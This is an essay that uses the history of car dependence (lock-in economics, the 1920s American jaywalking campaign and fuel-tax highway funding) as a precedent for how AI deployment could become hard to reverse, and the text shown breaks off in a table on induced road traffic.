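# How AI deployment could become hard to reverse: the precedent of the car

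## What makes a technology hard to reverse

The car is the usual example of a technology that reshaped the places that adopted it. In about fifty years it went from a rich person's novelty to something many towns and suburbs cannot function without, and efforts to undo that dependence have made slow and partial progress. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use the car as a precedent. In April 2026 the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury explained why his long critical essay on AI covered so little of what the systems do well. He argued that everyone already knows cars are fast, and that he was asking what would happen to the shape of cities. The blog post *If LLMs are cars, do we want a "car-centric" internet?* applies the same idea to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. It suggests that as site owners rebuild the web for AI agents, slow browsing by people becomes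 harder, much as walking does in a city laid out for driving.

The car is a useful precedent for AI if we can identify the mechanisms that made cars hard to give up and then look for each of them in AI. Without that step, the analogy can support almost any conclusion, since cars brought mobility as well as sprawl. Economists and scholars of technology have studied such mechanisms since at least the 1980s. They agree on much of how the mechanisms work but disagree about whether the result should be called a mistake.

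### Car dependence

*The political economy of car dependence* (Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) defines a car-dependent transport system as one in which heavy car use has become a main way of meeting human needs and has largely displaced less carbon-intensive alternatives. The displacement is the important part, because people in a town where most residents drive can still stop driving if the trams run. Without trams, they need a car to get to work or to a doctor, whatever they think of cars.

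Mattioli and colleagues identify five elements of a car-dependent system: the car industry, the provision of roads and other car infrastructure, land use (above all urban sprawl), the provision of public transport, and a culture of car consumption. They argue that the links between these elements keep the dependence going. For instance, developers build suburbs on the assumption that nearly everyone has a car, and people then need one to take part in ordinary life there.

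The car industry's economic importance gave it political influence. The all-steel car body of the 1920s removed several production bottlenecks and made mass production possible, but it also required large investments in plants that turned out one or a few models in high volume. Few outsiders could afford to enter the business, and existing firms could not easily leave because they could not recover the money they had invested in their plants. By 2005 the industry had a worldwide turnover of €1.9 trillion and about 5 per cent of the world's manufacturing jobs. Governments came to treat some companies, and even single factories, as too big to fail. Mattioli and colleagues borrow the term "state dependence" to describe how officials who rely on the industry for jobs and tax revenue often help it without any lobbying.

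The paper is a narrative review that draws examples from different countries and decades. It makes a good case that the five elements can reinforce one another, but it does not measure how much each contributes, so it cannot show which one a city should tackle first.

### Degrees of reversibility

A society can reverse a technology to the extent that it can undo its adoption without spending more money, effort or time than people would accept in practice. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree. A country could physically tear up its motorways, but we learn very little from this about how reversible they are.

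Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to define the extreme case. Following Verbruggen, they call a change irreversible when its effects last a long time, nobody can undo it except perhaps at enormous expense, and what it creates, damages or destroys is irreplaceable. Because nobody can be sure that a social change is irreversible in theory, they prefer the term "practically irreversible" for a change that, once it has happened, no motivated group could reverse with the will, knowledge and resources it has. They describe two ways a technology can cause such a change. People may build it so deeply into daily life that removing it would kill many of them, as with electricity, or it may permanently alter incentives, as nuclear weapons did for relations between great powers.

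It is unclear whether the car meets this demanding test. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list the internal combustion engine, alongside electricity, as a historical analogue for AI that transforms most of society. Yet some cities have cut car use substantially, so a particular city's reliance on cars is not practically irreversible in their sense. The result depends on whether the test is applied to the existence of engines or to how much a given place relies on them. Whether AI can be reversed likewise depends on what exactly would be undone.

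Path dependence and lock-in are easy to confuse. Path dependence means only that earlier choices or accidents change which later choices are attractive or possible. Lock-in is stronger. It means that a technology is so difficult or expensive to leave that people stay with it even if they would not choose it afresh. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "lock-in" without judging whether the path was good, which is sensible because the term also covers technologies that hardly anyone wants to leave, such as electricity.

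How hard a technology is to reverse also depends on whether people rely on one supplier or on the technology itself. Supplier dependence is trouble in leaving one company's product for a rival's. Drivers have little of it, since someone who dislikes Ford can buy a Toyota. But someone who dislikes driving and lives in a suburb without buses depends on the technology, because they would struggle to do without a car from any company. Much writing on AI governance concerns suppliers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), for example, points to AI platforms that give their customers capabilities they cannot get elsewhere. A company might solve that problem completely, by arranging its software so that it can swap one firm's model for another's in a day, and still be unable to work without a model because the staff who once did the job have left. Gradual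 disempowerment, a feared slow loss of human influence as AI takes over such work, concerns dependence on the technology far more than dependence on any one supplier.

Making products from different suppliers work together can reduce dependence on any one supplier but deepen dependence on the technology. Buyers take less risk in adopting such products, so more of them do. *Locked into the car* (Nic Raghnaill, 2014) lists interoperable components among the reasons the gasoline car succeeded, along with mass production, low prices and effective marketing.

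### Increasing returns to adoption

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known formal account of lock-in, following an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). His account rests on increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more useful or cheaper for each user as more people use it. Makers learn from experience and improve the product. Users may also gain directly from one another, as owners of the same type of video recorder do when they swap tapes.

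Suppose that two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Before anyone has adopted either technology, B is worth 10 and A is worth 6 to half of the users. For the other half, the values are reversed. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next user. Each user picks the technology that is worth more to them when they arrive, and keeps it.

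At first, everyone follows their own taste. Suppose a newcomer who prefers technology B gets a benefit of 6 from A and 10 from B, plus 0.1 for each existing adopter. If A has 60 adopters and B has 30, the newcomer gets 6 + 6 = 12 from A and 10 + 3 = 13 from B, and chooses B. If A has 75 adopters and B still has 30, the comparison becomes 13.5 against 13, and the newcomer chooses A despite preferring B. Everyone who comes later also chooses A, because each new adopter widens the gap. The tipping point is the size of the preference divided by the gain per adopter, which here is (10 − 6) / 0.1 = 40, so B gets no new adopters once A leads by more than 40. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out this formula step by step.

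Which technology wins depends on the order in which people arrive. Each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one, until one technology is more than 40 ahead. With these numbers, that takes roughly 1,700 adoptions on average, and a technology that is 20 ahead before then already has about a three-in-four chance of taking the whole market. Even an observer who knew everyone's tastes exactly could not predict the winner. Without increasing returns, the chance differences would average out, and the market would settle near an even split.

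In the model, delay also raises the subsidy needed to bring users who lean towards B back to it. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 per person is enough when A leads by 50, but it takes more than 36 when A leads by 400. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies, the ordinary tools of economic policy, cannot shift a market after lock-in, while a very large subsidy may move everyone to the other technology and drive out the previously dominant one.

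So far neither outcome is worse than the other, since half the users would have preferred each. Arthur then changed the numbers so that everybody has the same preferences and B improves faster:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Benefit from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first user chooses A because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth only 4. A is then worth 10.1 to the second user, who also chooses it, and so does everyone after that. Each user chooses sensibly, but the group ends up with the worse technology, because after 90 adoptions A is worth 19 to the next user, while B would have been worth 31 if it had been adopted as many times.

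Arthur offered the car engine as a possible real case. He suggested that gasoline gained a small, temporary lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two designs outdid the steam cars of the day, that large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to it, and that steam might have done as well or better with equal development. These dates fit awkwardly with the sales figures Nic Raghnaill reports for 1899, when American buyers took 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and only 936 gasoline cars. Nic Raghnaill's explanation relies less on chance. Electric car makers sold to a select clientele at high prices, and by 1914 an electric car cost $2,950 on average while a Ford town car cost $440. A gap that large looks more like the result of a business strategy than of a small accident, though falling costs from mass production are themselves a form of increasing returns.

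People would have been driving cars whether steam or gasoline had won, so Arthur's example of road and rail is closer to car dependence. If each becomes cheaper per ton as it carries more freight, a well-timed lobbying campaign or a new industrial region can shift traffic towards one, and the other then suffers chronic underinvestment. Arthur also noted that rivals can share the market if the gains from further adoption run out, a limit that matters for any young technology.

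### Sunk cost and complementary investment

Increasing returns explain why new users keep joining. Money already spent explains why existing owners stay, even when a technology gains nothing from popularity.

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and 10 a year to run, and brings in 25 a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, it earns 15 a year over its running costs, or 150 in all. After construction costs, that leaves 50, or 5 a year. The plant also harms its neighbours. A government that counts both the earnings and the harm should refuse permission to build if the harm is worth more than 5 a year. Once the plant is built, the 100 is a sunk cost that closing it cannot recover. Closing it would give up 15 a year, so the same government, with the same values, should close the plant only if the harm exceeds 15 a year.

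Harm between 5 and 15 a year is therefore too high to justify building the plant but too low to justify closing it once it is built. With harm of 10, building the plant leaves society 50 worse off over the decade, and closing it on the day it opens leaves society another 50 worse off. The plant can keep running even if nobody is captured or irrational. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) describes the same logic inside a single firm, which will keep using old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running new equipment. If a better plant costs only 6 a year to run but 100 to build, its full cost over a decade is 16 a year, so the firm keeps the old plant, which costs 10 a year to run.

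On its own, this effect ends after ten years, when the plant wears out and the threshold for building another drops back to 5. For that reason Puffert, in the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, calls durable equipment the most trivial form of path dependence. His main example, railway gauge, has lasted far longer. More than half of the world's railway mileage has rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width that the engineer George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. None of the original equipment is still in use, and engineers have mostly favoured a wider gauge. But track and wheels have to fit each other and hardly ever wear out at the same time, so each replacement has to match whatever is still in service.

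Suppose the plant wears out in pieces, and spending 30 on repairs keeps it running for another ten years. The repairs then cost 3 a year, so the plant is worth keeping unless its harm exceeds 12, and the threshold never returns to 5. Car-dependent places have a lot of complementary investment of this kind, meaning spending that pays off only if the technology stays in use. Nic Raghnaill lists roads, car parks, repair shops, refuelling stations and the network that distributes fuel. These come up for renewal in different years, and renewing each one looks cheap compared with everything else that depends on it.

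### The dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why it is hard to decide about a technology early, when reversing it would be easier. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but they could not have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline. By the time these problems were obvious, change was difficult because so many other technologies had grown up around the car and would have had to change with it.

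In the plant example, the threshold is only 5 while society has to guess at the harm, and has risen to 15 by the time society learns how large the harm is.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He recommended choices whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. These included keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Economists would say that such remedies preserve option value, the value of being able to decide later, when more is known.

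Collingridge admitted that making a technology easy to correct costs money. Croy objects that the right amount to spend depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. A manufacturer in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution that no one foresaw. Croy makes a more modest proposal, that some of the versions of a technology under development should always be easy to correct. He adds that ignorance is seldom complete. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than anyone could have forecast those of the first cars.

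Both points apply to AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma is sharper for AI, because developers keep deploying systems in high-stakes sectors where the damage may show only after it is serious. It also argues that Collingridge never thought the dilemma insurmountable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* calls for evaluating large AI systems before the dependencies around them become hard to reverse. That timing is surely right, but Croy's difficulty remains, because an early evaluation can draw only on what is known at the time.

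### When lock-in is a mistake

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but deny that these effects are usually harmful. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists, but no better one was available. For example, a factory's owners may use the same power system for decades and have no reason to regret choosing it. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time that it would. In the third, people knew of a better option and could have taken it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third degree shows that a market has failed, and they doubt that it happens often, because someone can usually profit from preventing it.

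Arthur's second table illustrates this. Suppose a company owns technology B and knows how its value will grow. It can pay the first user 6 to make up the difference between B and A, the second 5.7, and less to each user after that. After 20 users and total payments of about 63, people will choose B without being paid, and the company can recover its money from later users, who gain far more. Arthur had ruled this out by assuming that nobody owns either technology.

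The company's plan works only if it can foresee the numbers in the table. Puffert's reply centres on this point. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that Arthur's approach applies precisely where people choose on limited information. A technology may become locked in before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. Liebowitz and Margolis would classify such a case as second-degree path dependence and say that no one did anything wrong. Puffert answers that market failure was never the main concern of those who study path dependence, and that the two sides have therefore often argued about different questions.

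The sceptics are clearly right about the facts in at least one case, the QWERTY keyboard. It is the standard example of a bad lock-in because it supposedly held off a much better layout, the Dvorak. Arthur's 1983 paper repeated a report that the Dvorak was 35 per cent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. With a gap that small, the gains might never cover the cost of retraining typists. A claim that a society is stuck with an inferior technology needs evidence that the alternative was better, and the claim that steam cars could have matched gasoline ones has never been fully tested.

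Their test is less useful for judging reversibility than it seems, though, because it is based on whether someone made a mistake, and a city can be in serious trouble even if no one did. If the planners of 1908 could not have foreseen smog, car dependence is second-degree and no one is to blame, but it is just as expensive to reverse. The test also includes the cost of arranging a change, so if getting millions of people to switch together is too expensive, staying put is efficient by definition.

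By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, whether a choice was an avoidable mistake depends on what people knew when they made it. Nobody in 1908 had watched a society become dependent on cars. People deploying AI today cannot foresee its particular harms much better than Collingridge would have expected, but they know from the car how investment and lost alternatives make a technology harder to abandon. If they pass over a version of AI that would have been easier to undo and just as good for the purpose, that would be an avoidable mistake.

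## How American streets were given to cars, 1910s to 1930s

In 1910 Americans could walk, stop to talk and let their children play almost anywhere in a city street. By 1930 most busy streets were for vehicles only, except at crosswalks. This change came before most of the motorways and suburbs that made car dependence expensive to undo. In *Street Rivals* (2007), adapted from his book *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton argues that people had to accept the street as a place for cars before engineers could rebuild it for driving.

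### Who had a right to the street

Under the common law, everyone had an equal right to use the road, but not to endanger or obstruct others. A 1926 traffic survey of Chicago noted that the law still let pedestrians use any part of any street at any time. Drivers had a much heavier duty of care. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* reports that New York's Court of Appeals reasoned in 1913 that because cars were so large and heavy, their drivers were responsible for the safety of the streets. Ten years later, a New York traffic judge called driving a privilege that the state could limit or withdraw.

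Courts applied these principles. In 1921, a judge struck down a Joliet, Illinois, rule that required pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A safety expert complained in 1923 that the average juror made the car owner pay no matter who was responsible for the accident.

Speed limits were also very low. In 1906 the median state limit for cities was ten miles per hour, and by 1919 Indiana had only raised its limit from eight to ten. People bought cars largely because they were faster than horses, and drivers who obeyed these limits lost much of that advantage. Norton writes that using a car as intended therefore meant misusing the streets.

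### Deaths and the Cincinnati vote

Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, and half of them were children under 16, according to *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode featuring Norton. Cities built monuments to the children, and safety campaigners held parades with floats that showed cars as demons.

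Police could hardly enforce the low speed limits, so many people wanted cars to be fitted with governors, devices that capped their speed. In a 1926 survey, 318 police chiefs favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car businesses paid for a large campaign against the ordinance, and voters rejected it by seven to one.

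Norton treats the vote as the moment when the car industry and its allies, who called themselves "motordom", learned that they had to fight for a place in the city. Money no doubt helped the "no" side, but a seven-to-one defeat is hard to explain by advertising alone. Many people who were angry about the deaths must have been unwilling to slow every car to 25 miles per hour.

### The campaign against jaywalking

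Campaigners turned to ridicule because rules for pedestrians had mostly failed. Cities began painting crosswalks in about 1915, but most people ignored them. In Kansas City, women used their parasols to hit policemen who tried to keep them out of the roadway.

"Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, so a "jay walker" was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. The insult could at first apply to people who got in the way of others on the sidewalk, but motorists and safety campaigners narrowed it to people who got in the way of cars. In 1913 a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted it through a megaphone at careless pedestrians in Syracuse. In 1920 San Francisco campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms. In 1921 Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn, but that conditions had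 changed. One Michigan couple collected about 15 of these warnings by deliberately crossing outside the crosswalks.

Newspapers also tried an insult for drivers, "jay driver", and in 1922 the American Automobile Association held a contest to name the motoring equivalent of a jaywalker, paying $25 for the winning suggestion, "flivverboob". Neither word caught on. Norton suggests that "jay driver" lacked a powerful sponsor and did not quite fit, because few people thought of car owners as bumpkins.

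The industry also tried to influence how newspapers reported accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave reporters blank forms for recording accidents. It collected the completed forms, decided who was to blame and sent the statistics back to the papers. Before the first forms came in, George Graham, who led the effort, was saying that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed a fashion for blaming jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. In five large newspapers, Norton found 119 articles that used the word in all the years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

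Cobb rightly said that statistics on blame depended on the statistician's viewpoint. If a driver hits a child in the middle of the block, the driver is at fault if the street is open to everyone, but the child is at fault if the street is for vehicles. Statisticians had to decide who belonged in the street before they could count who was to blame, so their figures could not settle that question.

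### The Los Angeles ordinance

Other cities regulated pedestrians before Los Angeles did. Minneapolis and Boston had rules by 1910 but barely enforced them, and Kansas City banned jaywalking in 1912, as Norton explains in an interview with Hill (2025), in *Walk*. The Los Angeles rules mattered more because other cities copied them.

They came from the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, a private group of businessmen despite its official-sounding name. The electric railways had seats on it, but car interests dominated. Its head, Paul Hoffman, sold Studebaker cars. In July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a former English teacher who was writing a Harvard doctorate on city traffic, to draft an ordinance. Three decades later, Hoffman was frank about his motives. "I claim no altruism whatsoever for that early interest," he said in a speech that Norton quotes in Planetizen (2024).

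McClintock wrote that roadways, except at crosswalks and safety zones, were primarily for vehicles and streetcars. In business districts pedestrians could cross only at crosswalks and had to obey the signals. Where there were no signals, they could stop traffic by raising a hand. He told the press that the old rule of equal rights "must give way before the requirements of modern transportation". The mayor vetoed the ordinance because he thought turning cars would endanger people on the crossings, but the council overrode him. It took effect on 24 January 1925, without a referendum, according to Streetsblog USA's *Why Americans Don’t Walk* (2025).

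Having learned from earlier failures, the local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while every radio station broadcast nightly talks on the new rules. Police then mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that passers-by would stare. The stares embarrassed people into obeying, and the lack of fines kept cases away from judges who might have ruled for the pedestrian.

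In 1927 and 1928, a national committee led by a Cadillac salesman turned the ordinance into a model for other cities, and the US Department of Commerce issued the model as its own recommendation. The committee left out the pedestrian's right to stop traffic with a raised hand. Cities could ignore the model, and many that adopted it enforced it only occasionally.

These rules came late in the spread of the car, while the rebuilding of cities was still at an early stage. The table compares their dates with national car registrations from FRED's *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States*.

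| Year | Registered passenger cars | Rules for streets |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 0.5 million | A few cities have pedestrian rules, with little enforcement |
| 1912 | 0.9 million | Kansas City bans jaywalking |
| 1923 | 13.5 million | Cincinnati voters reject speed governors |
| 1925 | 17.5 million | The Los Angeles ordinance takes effect |
| 1930 | 23.1 million | 23 cities outside California and three states have adopted all or part of the model |

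By 1925 the country had about three-quarters as many cars as it would have in 1930, roughly one for every seven people. In Los Angeles, vehicle registrations had quadrupled between 1914 and 1922, according to Metro Primary Resources' *When Los Angeles was declared to have hit “Peak Car”…in 1920!*. The ordinance therefore cannot be the reason so many people had bought cars. But drivers were still a minority in cities, where streetcars ran almost everywhere, and few people in the streetcar or car business expected that to change. In 1920 the president of the Pacific Electric railway said that competition from the car had already peaked. Cities adopted the new rules when there were enough drivers to organise, but before most people needed to drive.

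### How a rule comes to look natural

Children cannot play safely in a street while cars drive along it at 30 miles per hour, so someone has to decide who gets to use the space. The Los Angeles ordinance gave most of it to vehicles.

People then adapted, more from fear than from respect for the law. Hardly anyone in Los Angeles used the right to stop traffic with a raised hand because, as the *Los Angeles Times* noted, no pedestrian believed the cars would stop. Parents taught their children to keep out of the road. Voters approved a bond issue for pedestrian tunnels near schools, which protected children and let cars move faster.

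Once people had adapted, the rule seemed simply to describe how streets worked, since a road with few people in it looked like a road for cars. Traffic engineers began to count people crossing as a cause of delay, and some cities later removed marked crosswalks because they supposedly gave pedestrians a false sense of security. In 1925, 1,300 Detroit schoolchildren watched a student jury convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentence him to wash blackboards for a week. Those children would grow up with little memory of streets being used any other way.

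Eventually the pedestrians' claim to the street was no longer part of the debate. In 1924 a standard dictionary defined a jaywalker as someone who crossed without observing the traffic regulations for pedestrians, which took for granted that such regulations should exist. Drivers had once needed to explain why they should have priority, but now anyone who wanted to give the street back to pedestrians had to justify taking something away from drivers.

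This process needs no increasing returns and very little sunk cost, at least at first. A council can write an ordinance at almost no cost and repeal it in an afternoon. The ordinance becomes hard to reverse as people buy cars, choose homes and build roads on the assumption that it will stay. Several American governments have relaxed their jaywalking laws, including Virginia in 2020, California in 2022 and New York City in 2024. Norton welcomes the California law but does not think it has made the country walkable again. Repeal restores a right to cross the street, but the shops are still as far away and the traffic is still as fast.

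### Measuring the norm today

Psychologists have tried to measure how differently people judge driving from other activities. *Motonormativity*, a 2023 paper by Walker, Tapp and Davis, defines its title as the shared and largely unconscious assumption that travel is, and must remain, mainly by car. In October 2016 the polling company YouGov put the paper's questions to 2,157 British adults. It randomly gave 1,053 of them five statements about driving. The other 1,104 got the same statements with a few words changed to make them about something else.

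The table gives the effect of the wording change as φ, which is 0 if the wording makes no difference to whether people agree and 1 if it completely determines their answer.

| Statement about driving | Changed version | φ |
|---|---|---|
| If someone's car is stolen from the street, it is their own fault and the police should not have to act | Someone's belongings | 0.53 |
| A delivery driver may bend a few health and safety rules to keep the business profitable | A chef | 0.03 |
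| Anyone driving has to accept that they could be seriously injured | Anyone working | 0.35 |
| There is no point expecting people to drive less, so society must accept the consequences | Drink less alcohol | 0.23 |
| People should not drive in crowded areas where others have to breathe the fumes | Smoke | 0.64 |

In the last pair, 75 per cent agreed that people should not smoke where others have to breathe in the fumes, but only 17 per cent said the same of driving. Only the pair about delivery drivers and chefs showed no difference, perhaps because respondents did not identify with a professional driver. People who rarely or never drove mostly answered as drivers did, though 31 per cent of them agreed with the statement about car fumes, compared with 18 per cent of drivers.

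The experiment by Walker and colleagues is good evidence that many people hold driving to a looser standard, though they admit that they picked questions likely to show a difference. It cannot separate habit from a reasonable view that people need their cars, and the two are hard to distinguish in a car-dependent place. Driving gets people to work and smoking does not, so a person could object to both kinds of fumes and still want to ban only one. A street is also a normal place to keep a car but an odd place to leave a suitcase. Walker and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it nonsensical to judge the same kind of harm differently according to its source.

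The survey also cannot show that laws like the Los Angeles ordinance created the norm. The transport campaigner Adam Tranter points out in *The car made pedestrians second-class citizens* that Britain has no jaywalking offence. The British evidently came to make allowances for driving without such a law.

### How much the industry's campaign mattered

Norton says the change was neither a natural evolution nor the choice of a democratic majority. Other historians give the public a larger role. Bottles (1987), in *Bad Rail Service Began L.A.'s Auto Obsession*, argues that people in Los Angeles turned to cars because they were fed up with the electric railways, which ran too few streetcars and bribed officials. His best evidence is from 1920, five years before the ordinance, when the city council banned downtown parking to relieve congestion. Merchants lost customers, and suburban women complained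 that they could no longer get to the shops. The two groups organised a protest parade of cars, and the council gave in within a few weeks (Los Angeles Times, 2021). The historian Virginia Scharff, whose work the history site Bunk describes, found that men harassed women on the streetcars, which gave women a particular reason to prefer driving.

Clay McShane's history of the car in American cities puts more weight on city planners, who early on wanted to rebuild downtowns around cars. Peter Baldwin's study of Hartford, Connecticut, found that new traffic rules and safety measures pushed pedestrians out of the streets. Safety was a real motive as well as a useful slogan, since keeping people away from fast cars does prevent deaths. Slowing the cars would have prevented them too.

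These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. Bottles explains why people wanted cars and why a council that restricted them got into trouble. Norton explains why drivers got priority over pedestrians, which does not follow from the popularity of cars. He makes this distinction in Streetsblog USA, writing that Americans chose cars but not unwalkable streets.

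The documents leave little doubt about what the industry intended. Hoffman admitted his motive, and Graham announced his findings before he had any data. The documents are much weaker evidence of what the campaign achieved. Nobody has compared similar cities with and without it, and Norton concedes that the *Los Angeles Times* may have favoured cars simply because its readers did. He also found that most pedestrians kept crossing wherever they thought it was safe, whatever the law said. Cars would probably have taken over most busy streets anyway, and the campaign probably made the takeover faster and more complete. Norton has called the story of the Los Angeles ordinance "a simplification, but a fair simplification", which seems about right if the story is about who wrote the rules.

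In *The Jaywalking Analogy Is Making Us Stupid*, the transport writer Andrew Miller (2026) accepts that planning for cars did lasting harm. But he objects that urbanists now use the jaywalking story as a reflex, treating any new complaint about pedestrians as a repeat of the 1920s before they have looked at the evidence. In 2025, he had argued that people were stepping in front of driverless taxis because they knew the cars would stop, and that this would eventually clog the streets. The writer Lloyd Alter replied by asking whether the taxis would bring "Jaywalking 2.0".

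Miller is right that a resemblance to the 1920s does not refute his argument, but the resemblance is closer than he allows. His preferred remedy, in Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, was social disapproval, reinforced by a loud alarm on the taxi that would make everyone in the street look at the offender. The Los Angeles police used whistles for the same purpose in 1925. Miller could still be right about the delays, but before taxis are fitted with these alarms, someone should ask whether pedestrians ought to be the ones who give way.

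## Highways paid for by an earmarked fuel tax

The new traffic rules gave drivers priority in the street, but drivers also needed smooth roads. American states raised much of the money for these with a tax on gasoline, which many of them reserved for roads. In those states, driving brought in money for new roads, and new roads led to more driving.

### The state fuel taxes

As late as 1889, most American states relied on compulsory labour to maintain their roads. Men owed a few days' work a year, and many treated it as a chance to swap stories, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *The Gas Tax At 100* (2019). Cars needed better surfaces than horses did. By 1914 every state registered motor vehicles, and about 90 per cent of the fee revenue went to roads. But an owner paid the same fee whether they drove every day or once a month.

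On 25 February 1919, Oregon became the first state to tax motor fuel, at one cent a gallon. The *Oregonian* newspaper had argued that such a tax would charge people in proportion to their use of the roads and would make tourists contribute. The tax was cheap to collect because the state taxed four wholesalers instead of every filling station. Legislators had expected about $150,000 a year, but it raised more than $290,000 in its first six months. Within a decade, all 48 states had a fuel tax.

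During the Depression, some states spent part of the fuel tax money on schools and unemployment relief instead of roads. The road lobby, a loose alliance of carmakers, oil companies, truckers, road builders and motoring clubs, called this "diversion". Weeks and MacDonald describe a Highway and Building Congress that demanded an end to diversion after hearing that making and running cars employed 3.6 million people.

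The federal government took the lobby's side. The Federal Highway Administration's *FHWA By Day* records that the Hayden-Cartwright Act of 1934 penalised states that diverted motor taxes. Under the U.S. Code's *Sec. 126* (1997), a state could lose up to a third of its federal highway aid if it spent less of these taxes on roads than its laws had required in June 1934. States could therefore keep existing diversions, but new ones could cost them federal aid. The rule was still in force in January 1998.

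Many states also wrote the restriction into their constitutions, where a new majority in the legislature could not simply repeal it. In Arizona, nearly 73 per cent of voters approved such an amendment in 1952, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Measure Nos. 100-101, Fuel Tax Revenue Dedicated to Roads Amendment (1952)*. By 1988, 24 states had one, according to a memorandum by Lloyd Jones, an Alaska state senator who wanted his state to follow them (Jones 1988). The Montana Constitution's *Highway revenue non-diversion* clause is looser than most, since three-fifths of the legislature can vote to spend the money on something else. States also borrowed against the tax. *Trends in Highway Financial Practices* describes the growing popularity of bonds secured only by motor taxes, which gave lenders a claim on the revenue.

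A fuel tax that funds road repairs can fairly be defended as a price drivers pay for the wear they cause. But the tax covered only the cost of the road, not the deaths and smoke from driving. Earmarking also meant that legislators never had to weigh roads against schools or railways when spending the money, so they had no regular occasion to ask whether another road was the best use of it.

### The bargain of 1956

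Congress introduced a federal gasoline tax of one cent a gallon in 1932 to help balance the budget, and the road lobby tried for more than twenty years to get rid of it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Ask the Rambler* reports that in 1947 hundreds of highway users' organisations petitioned against federal motor taxes. Arthur Butler, a General Motors executive, argued that the federal government should pay for its road aid out of general taxation because everybody benefited from the roads.

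The lobby changed its mind when it saw what the tax could buy. Weingroff's *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956* describes a plan that a committee led by the retired general Lucius Clay proposed in 1955. The government would borrow $25 billion to build a national network of interstate highways and repay it from gasoline tax over 30 years. The committee was counting on traffic to keep growing, which would raise revenue without an increase in the tax rate.

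The Senate rejected the plan by 60 votes to 31. Harry Byrd, one of its main opponents, disliked borrowing and did not want to commit the tax for 30 years. The House then rejected a bill to pay for the highways with higher taxes, after truckers, oil companies and tyre makers campaigned against it. In 1956 these groups accepted a compromise. Congress raised the fuel tax from two cents to three and credited it, along with other taxes on road users, to a new Highway Trust Fund that could pay only for highways.

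The National Archives' *National Interstate and Defense Highways Act (1956)* describes a programme of 41,000 miles of road, with $25 billion of federal money over 13 years. The federal government would pay 90 per cent of the construction cost, up from 50 per cent under a 1952 law and 60 per cent under a 1954 one.

The higher federal share changed which roads were worth building for a state. Suppose a city freeway costs $100 million and brings the state benefits worth $30 million. If the state pays half, it loses $20 million and should refuse. If it pays a tenth, it gains $20 million and should build, even though the country as a whole may lose $70 million. In 1956 the federal government offered nothing comparable to cities that wanted better buses or streetcars.

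### Whether new roads bring new traffic

Induced demand is extra traffic that appears because new road space makes driving easier. It is hard to measure because traffic can also lead to road building. Officials may add lanes where traffic is growing fast, which would make the roads appear to cause growth that would have happened anyway. They may also build roads to create work in declining places, which would hide the effect.

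Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They estimated the percentage rise in traffic on these highways when their total lane length increases by 1 per cent. They used three methods, each less exposed than the last to the problem that heavy traffic may itself lead to more road building.

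| What they compared | Rise in traffic for 1% more lanes |
|---|---|
| Different areas, allowing for population and geography | 0.86% |
| Changes within each area from one decade to the next | 1.00% |
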